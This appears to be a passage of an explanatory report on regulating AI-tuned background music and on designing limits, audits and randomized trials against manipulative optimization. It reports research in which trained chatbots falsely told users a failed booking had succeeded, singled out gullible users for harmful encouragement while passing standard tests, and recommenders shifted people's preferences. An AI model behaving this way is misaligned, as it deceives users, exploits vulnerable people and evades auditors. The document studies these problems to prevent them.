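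The pulse-tuned app might even avoid this duty. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of their bodies. A generator that learns which music precedes a sale at a given heart rate may never infer an emotion. Regulators could argue that predicting a purchase means inferring an intention, but it isn't obvious that they would be right. The rules are stricter at work and in education, where the Act bans inferring emotions except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore couldn't use AI to infer employees' moods and choose music to make them work faster.

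Companies that provide generators must also mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The rule covers images, video, audio and text, but not scents or vibrations. It does little for a shopper, who can't hear the mark in background music. Even with a visible label, the shopper would learn only that AI made the music, not how it was meant to affect them.

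Data protection law may be a bigger obstacle for the app. A customer's pulse is personal data and often counts as health data, which a company usually needs explicit consent to use.

### Enforcement and addictive design

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but not to address emotional influence. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that two new prohibitions under Article 5 have applied since 2 December. They cover apps that make fake nude pictures and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

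National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. There appears to be no published decision fining a company under Article 5(1)(a), so nobody knows whether courts will accept the Commission's examples. Customers may also have little basis for a complaint, because they can't see a generator's reward signal.

Regulators have done more about addictive design, using the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to their users. The Commission can therefore act without showing that a company manipulated a particular person. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a program that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations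 broke the law. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is examining similar questions about Snapchat. The TikTok cases concerned features that keep people watching, not the emotional effect of music or color.

Consumer law may soon cover such features directly. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this and another recent proposal, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

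EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to manipulate consumers. The ban could plausibly cover music in a shopping app, but not music in a physical shop. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out.

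The proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Consumer law would then clearly cover music that keeps people scrolling, even if they never buy anything. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But those circumstances must be grave enough to impair judgment, so the distressed gambler might qualify, while a tired or lonely shopper probably would not.

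Article 17 would require companies to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. For music, an off switch protects users better than a notice because it removes the stimulus, but users have to find the switch and decide to use it. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having companies turn off attention-maximizing features by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt businesses and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, thinks the proposal leaves too much to users.

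Patrick Grady, head of European technology policy at the technology think tank ITIF (2026), has the opposite concern. He calls addictive design a made-up category with no clinical evidence behind it, and asks whether the definition would make books and television addictive. He is right that heavy use alone doesn't establish addiction. But an off switch is a mild requirement that can be justified without a medical diagnosis, for example by the finding that many people would like to use their phones less.

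### The United States and UNESCO

The United States has no federal law equivalent to Article 5(1)(a). The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. This standard is broader than the EU's ban in one respect, because under the agency's 1980 policy statement a small harm to many people can be substantial. The supermarket's €78 million might therefore count, but only if the agency treated buying extra groceries as an injury. The same statement makes it hard to bring a case based only on emotional harm.

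The Federal Communications Commission declared subliminal techniques in broadcasting contrary to the public interest in 1974, but Congress has never banned them. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It would not cover a generator that learned to exploit gamblers without anyone intending it. Any broader American ban would face a constitutional challenge, because courts treat music and video games as protected speech.

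Some states have instead restricted the data that a closed loop needs. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's definition covers measurements of brain or nerve activity, such as EEG. It probably excludes a smartwatch's pulse readings, because the watch measures blood flow.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, transparency, and better government regulation of products that may influence behavior or encourage addiction, and it advises against non-medical uses of neurotechnology on children. It also addresses other bodily data that can reveal a person's mental state, so it comes closer than California's law to covering the smartwatch.

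Privacy rules of this kind mainly protect people whose brains or bodies a company measures. A company could use an encoding model like TRIBE v2 to tune an advertisement, then show it to millions of people without collecting any neural data from them.

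## How could a limit be written and tested?

A regulator could restrict the data a company collects, or it could limit the reward signal, the stimulus, the change in people's behavior, or the harm that follows.

### Five places for a limit

The table words each limit as a rule for a shop or app that uses tuned music.

| Rule | What an auditor would inspect | What the auditor would miss | What the rule might block |
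|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward:** do not tune music on what customers do | Training code and reward logs | Tuning on a stand-in, such as ratings of excitement | An exercise app that learns which music keeps a runner going |
| **Data:** do not use customers' bodily reactions | Sensors, permissions and stored data | Tuning on clicks or on an encoding model | Therapy that follows a patient's pulse |
| **Stimulus:** do not use listed sounds or tempos | The music itself | Effective sounds that nobody listed | Horror games, film scores and dance music |
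| **Effect:** do not change behavior by more than a stated amount | A randomized experiment | Large effects on a few people, and slow effects | A savings app that works well |
| **Harm:** do not cause serious losses | Debts, complaints and records of heavy spenders | Losses that nobody traces to the music, and manipulation without loss | Games that a few people play far too much |

The reward signal is the easiest part to inspect because it is written in code. But a reward can look harmless and still encourage harmful behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. An auditor who read only this reward would have seen a measure of customer satisfaction. In one setting, though, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see this.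 The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, because they rated that answer higher.

An auditor could check a limit on data by giving the app two invented customers who differ only in pulse and seeing whether they get different music. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) defines measures of this kind for systems that recommend content. Some of these capture how far other people's feedback changes what one person receives, which matters because a customer who shares no data may still hear music that the company tuned using other customers' data.

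Limits on the stimulus work best against physical dangers. British broadcasters restrict images that flash more than three times a second because these can trigger seizures, and anyone can check a recording for them. Emotional effects depend much more on the setting. For example, the same low string music can please a cinema audience that wants to be frightened and keep a distressed gambler playing.

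A cap on the size of an effect would block good effects as well as bad ones. Hadi and Valenzuela's vibrating phones, which got people to take 17 percent more steps, would exceed a 10 percent cap. A limit on harm avoids this problem, but it requires knowing in advance which harms to look for and how they arise. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never shows harmful content but shifts people's tastes until they are more likely to seek it out. Its algorithms raise clicks while keeping the likelihood of harm low, but they depend on a model of how tastes lead to harm, and nobody has such a model for background music.

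A regulator could apply the limits in sequence. Inspecting a reward signal might take days, while a good experiment takes thousands of people, so the regulator could use the inspection to decide who has to run the experiment. An incentive to change people is weak grounds for a ban on its own. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2023 paper on AI manipulation that a system whose output barely affects people will probably gain little from trying to change them.

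### A penalty for shifting preferences

Developers can also build a limit into the reward signal. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worry that, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender that plans ahead can score higher by changing what people want.

They describe a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *uₜ*, and the item the person chooses as another list, *xₜ*. The value of the item to the person is

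engagement = uₜᵀxₜ,

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. They then compare this value with the value of the same item under "safe" preferences, meaning ones that developed in a way the designers trust:

distance = sum over time of the average of (uₜᵀxₜ − uₜ^safeᵀxₜ).

The distance is large when people like what they get only because the system changed them. Carroll and colleagues use two kinds of safe preferences. One is the person's initial preferences, *u₀*. The other is the preferences the person would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. The full objective is to maximize the average of

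uₜᵀxₜ + ν₁ u₀ᵀxₜ + ν₂ uₜ^randomᵀxₜ,

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the two safe judgments count. Subtracting a moderate multiple of each distance from engagement comes to the same thing, apart from the scale.

Suppose a customer's preferences for jackets are 0.8 for warmth and 0.2 for showiness. Exciting music would change these to 0.1 and 0.9, and random music would change them to 0.7 and 0.3. A purely showy jacket has an engagement of 0.9 with exciting music, while a purely warm one has 0.8 with music that leaves the preferences unchanged. A system that maximizes only engagement therefore plays the exciting music and sells the showy jacket. A limited system also counts how well each jacket fits the customer's original preferences and the preferences random music would have produced. If both of these terms have a weight of 1, the showy jacket scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 and the warm one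 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3, so the system leaves the preferences unchanged and sells the warm jacket.

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users. The table shows total scores for recommenders that planned ahead.

| How the chosen items score | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences people had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
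| By their preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, people ended up engaged with things that they would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily. The training aimed to produce the gains in the lower rows, so they show that the method works as designed, not that anyone would be better off.

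The simulation was also a favorable test, since the researchers designed it so that manipulation would be rewarded. In real life nobody can observe *uₜ*, so a model has to infer it from people's choices by assuming how preferences lead to choices. Random recommendations aren't neutral, because even a random playlist can change a shopper's mood.

### Giving no credit for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, take a different approach. They leave the system free to affect people but remove its reason to. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, and their main example is a user's preferences. An ordinary system gives an action *a* the score

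expected reward of (a, Zₐ),

where *Zₐ* is the delicate state that results from the action. Under a path-specific objective, the score is

expected reward of (a, Z_default),

where *Z_default* is the state that would have resulted from some default action. The system therefore gets credit for everything the action achieves except what it achieves by changing the delicate state.

Suppose an app chooses which jacket to show and which music to play, the customer's arousal is delicate, and the default is ordinary music. The figures are invented.

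| Action | Expected spending | Expected spending if the customer had stayed calm |
|---|---|---|
| Warm jacket, ordinary music | €20 | €20 |
| Warm jacket, exciting music | €24 | €20 |
| Showy jacket, exciting music | €26 | €12 |

Ordinary training favors the showy jacket with exciting music. The path-specific objective uses the last column, so it favors the warm jacket but doesn't favor either kind of music.

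The last column is hard to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so developers must rely on simulations and extra assumptions. An auditor could confirm that a company uses the right formula but would find it much harder to confirm the numbers in it.

Removing the incentive also doesn't remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in a simulated news service where users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three versions of the objective slowed the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. But interests still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the service picked articles at random. The method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm. A shopper's mood probably isn't stable in this sense, since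 almost any music might change it.

The paper's simplest example shows another gap. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent won't push the person into the river, but it will take the short path if the person has already fallen in. An app built this way would have no incentive to make a customer anxious, but it could still take advantage of one who arrived anxious.

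In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), Sahbane, Ward and Åslund later tested the idea in two very small games. In one, a weak player can bluff by defending instead of retreating, and the path-specific objective produced honest play. In the other, a player can score only by influencing an opponent, and the agent learned nothing. A rival method, shielding, checks each strategy for deception before allowing it, and it led to honest and successful play in both games. But shielding needs a safe strategy to start from, and the check tried every possible situation, which would be impossible with real customers.

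The second game closely resembles the case of music. A jacket can sell because it is warm, but a tune can raise sales almost only by changing the listener. If the listener's whole state of mind is treated as delicate, every tune gets the same score, which in effect bans optimizing music for sales. Some people would welcome that ban, but the same objective would also rule out treatment by a therapist's software.

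### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticize both proposals for ignoring whether people want their preferences changed. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that changed this taste would be helping, but a penalty on preference shifts would discourage it. They propose learning people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences, and asking permission before changing anything, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. They admit that a system could get around this by changing the meta-preferences first.

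Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a similar criticism of the earlier work, including Carroll's own. They group the two proposals together because both judge a system by the preferences people would have had without it. A system held to this standard doesn't help people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, and it can still push them toward a bad outcome. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition leads him to become one, and he then hates the life.

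The 2024 paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious ones still gives a helpful test. A system passes if

value with the system, judged by θ ≥ value without the system, judged by θ

for every state of mind *θ* that the person could reach. Therapy passes if the patient would approve of it both when anxious and when calm. The shopping app fails if only the excited customer is glad of the jacket. But the test is strict enough to block some art. A course that taught people to love music they currently can't stand would fail, because the person who enrolls would judge the listening by their present taste.

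A regulator can measure how large a change is and ask people what they think of it, though no formula determines which changes are legitimate.

### A trial of tuned music

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an online clothes shop's tuned music changes what people buy. The company finishes tuning the music before the test begins. Researchers recruit new participants, because music chosen for its high score usually does worse with new listeners. They randomly assign each person to shop with no music, ordinary music or the tuned music. Everyone sees the same clothes with the same descriptions, pictures and prices, and spends their own money.

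The ordinary music should come from the same generator before tuning and play at the same volume. If it came from a stock library, any difference might be due to the generator rather than the tuning. Each music group should also hear many different tracks, since one track can do better than another by chance. Before the trial starts, the researchers name one main comparison, between average spending with optimized music and with ordinary music. They also record which items people choose and how many people buy something.

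After checkout, the researchers tell people what they heard and why, and offer a full refund. Suppose that 50 people in 100 buy something with ordinary music and 60 in 100 with optimized music. After the explanation, 5 of the 50 and 12 of the 60 return their purchase. That leaves 45 and 48 purchases, so the difference falls from 10 to 3. Counting kept purchases among everyone in a group is better than comparing refund rates among buyers, because the music may change who buys.

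Keeping a purchase is only weak evidence of consent. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that people often come to value a thing more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Someone who hardly cared about a jacket may grow fond of it because they bought it. People might also return a jacket they like because the experiment annoyed them, which would make consent look less common than it was. Asking "Would you like to keep it?" may also get a different answer from asking "Would you like your money back?"

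A fourth group could learn the music's purpose *before* shopping, which would test whether a notice weakens the music's effect.

### How many people?

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two averages:

people per group = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d².

Here *z₁* depends on how strict the test is, and *z₂* on its power, the chance of detecting a real effect. For the usual two-sided test at 5 percent with 80 percent power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting d = 0.2 therefore takes 2 × 2.80² / 0.04, or about 390 people per group. Detecting d = 0.1 takes about 1,570 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

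If spending varies between customers with a standard deviation of €30, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is worth €6 per customer and an effect of 0.1 is worth €3. It is safer to plan for the smaller effect, because optimized and ordinary music are two versions of the same thing. Naqvi and colleagues report that in education research, comparing a teaching method with no teaching typically gives effects of 0.7 to 1.0, while comparing two methods often gives only 0.1 to 0.3.

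With three groups of 1,570, the trial needs about 4,700 people. If the researchers gave all three comparisons equal standing, they would need a stricter significance threshold for each and about 2,090 people per group.

### Showing that an effect is small

A trial that finds no significant effect hasn't shown that the music is harmless. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner point out that such a result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the trial couldn't detect one. An *equivalence test* separates these cases. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then assume the true effect is at least that large and check whether the data contradict that assumption.

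The full procedure uses two such tests, one for each direction. A regulator concerned only about overspending needs only the upper test. At the 5 percent level, the music passes if the top of the 90 percent confidence interval is below the bound. The table assumes a bound of d = 0.1.

| People per group | Observed effect (d) | 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | −0.33 to 0.33 | Unresolved |
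| 1,570 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 | Below the bound |
| 1,570 | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 | Unresolved |
| 1,570 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 | The music raises spending |

For a one-sided test, *z₁* falls to 1.645 and the bound replaces *d* in the formula. If the true effect is zero, the researchers need 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.01, or about 1,240 people per group, for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is below 0.1. To show that it is between −0.1 and 0.1, they need about 1,710 per group.

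These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the true effect is zero, which *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes as conventional in trials of this type. If the music's true effect is 0.05, it is still below the bound, but the gap is half as wide, so the trial needs about 4,950 people per group.

The choice of test also determines who benefits from a poor experiment. If music stays legal until somebody finds a significant effect, a company can protect itself by running small trials. If the company must instead show that the effect is below a bound, it has a strong incentive to run large ones.

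There is no universal rule for setting the bound. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing it before the study, based on the smallest effect of interest. In medicine, *Superiority and non-inferiority* suggests asking expert clinicians and patients, and a regulator could similarly ask customers how much extra spending they would object to. It would also be wise to state the bound in euros, because a bound set in standard deviations allows more extra spending in shops where spending varies more. With a standard deviation of €30, a bound of 0.1 standard deviations allows €3 per visit, twice the extra spending in the supermarket example.

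### Small averages and large losses

Suppose the optimized music makes 1 customer in 100 spend €100 more and doesn't affect anyone else. Average spending rises by €1, an effect of about 0.03. A trial with 1,570 people per group would more likely than not show that the effect is below the bound, even though 10,000 out of a million customers would each spend €100 more.

Optimization can produce this pattern. In a therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of their simulated users give high ratings for harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent. It encouraged their harmful behavior and gave nearly everyone else suitable advice. Such chatbots often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to filter bad conversations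 out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. These experiments used only text, and it isn't known whether a music generator could identify vulnerable listeners as easily, though an app with access to someone's pulse and spending history would have plenty of information to use.

To catch such effects, the researchers should compare the heaviest spenders as well as the averages. They could count how many people in each group spend more than a threshold, such as €120. Detecting a rise in that share from 0.5 to 1.5 percent would require about 1,550 people per group, so the planned trial is just large enough. They should choose the threshold before seeing the data, because anyone who searches enough subgroups afterwards will find one that seems to have been harmed.

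### Personal tuning and repeated visits

A system that adapts to each customer has no final stimulus to test. Researchers can instead test the procedure by fixing the learning rules and letting the system adapt to new people. An extra control group should hear music that the system made for somebody else. The MindMelody study lacked this comparison.

The trial also has to last long enough for the system to learn, so the main outcome could be spending on the tenth visit. Ten visits by one person don't count as ten people, however. If any two visits by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the number of visits shrinks by a factor of

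1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5,

so ten visits carry about as much information as 1.8 visits by different people.

Longer trials also make it harder to tell whether people stand by their choices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalized system gradually shifts what users want toward its own commercial or political ends and then appears to be serving their wishes. After six months with the app, a customer may sincerely endorse purchases they would have rejected at the start. To check for this, researchers could record how much people want to spend before the trial and compare their later spending with both that figure and the control groups' spending.

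### The ethics of testing

Explaining the music's purpose beforehand may change its effect, so participants have to agree to a study without knowing exactly what it tests. Psychologists often accept this if the risk is low and they explain everything afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues explained their manipulation experiments with a video, written text and a compulsory quiz to check that people understood. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* argues for studying manipulation as people experience it, but with tasks that don't cause lasting harm. In the clothes shop, a spending cap and full refunds would prevent such harm.

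Deciding whether to include vulnerable people is harder. Compulsive buyers face the greatest risk from tuned music, so a trial without them could make dangerous music appear safe, but including them exposes them to the danger. The researchers could start with people at low risk and admit others only if the first results look mild and an independent committee can stop the trial. The EU AI Act's exemption for research before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Act's ban on harmful manipulation could apply to the trial.

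Companies already run comparisons like this on their customers, usually without asking them. In 2014, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University drew wide criticism after reporting that they had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's news feeds. A regulator could demand the records of past comparisons and learn a lot without exposing anyone to new stimuli, though companies seldom record whether people later regretted their purchases.

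A trial can also do harm, because it can leave the company with music proved to raise spending. The regulator could require the company to delete any version that fails the trial.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Simulated users would avoid most of these ethical problems and cost almost nothing. They also predict some human behavior. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), a simulator's predicted rewards had a correlation of 0.70 with real users' ratings, accounting for about half of the variation. But predicting how music will change what people buy is harder than predicting how much they will like a product.

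*SimUSER* (2025) describes a test of repeated exposure. Fifty simulated users scrolled through recommendations that contained only action and horror films, and after about 20 pages they began to rate those genres higher. The result is plausible because people often come to like what they see repeatedly, but the language model may have reproduced the effect from psychology textbooks in its training data. Real viewers might have tired of horror by page 50. The paper recommends more validation.

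Simulations are least reliable for systems that have trained on them. Carroll and colleagues used a learned model of their users to train a recommender without the penalty. The model estimated this manipulative recommender's total across the three scores at 7.17, more than double the true total of 3.36. Its estimate for the recommender with the penalty was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52), and it still ranked the two correctly.

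An equivalence test on simulated users would be especially misleading. With a million simulated users, the confidence interval would be very narrow, but it would describe only the simulator. The simulator's error could be larger than the bound, and adding more simulated users would not reveal it. Researchers still have to play a piece of music to people to show that it has little effect on them. Simulations are more useful for finding out what a reward encourages, as in the booking experiment, and for rejecting dangerous versions before anyone hears them.
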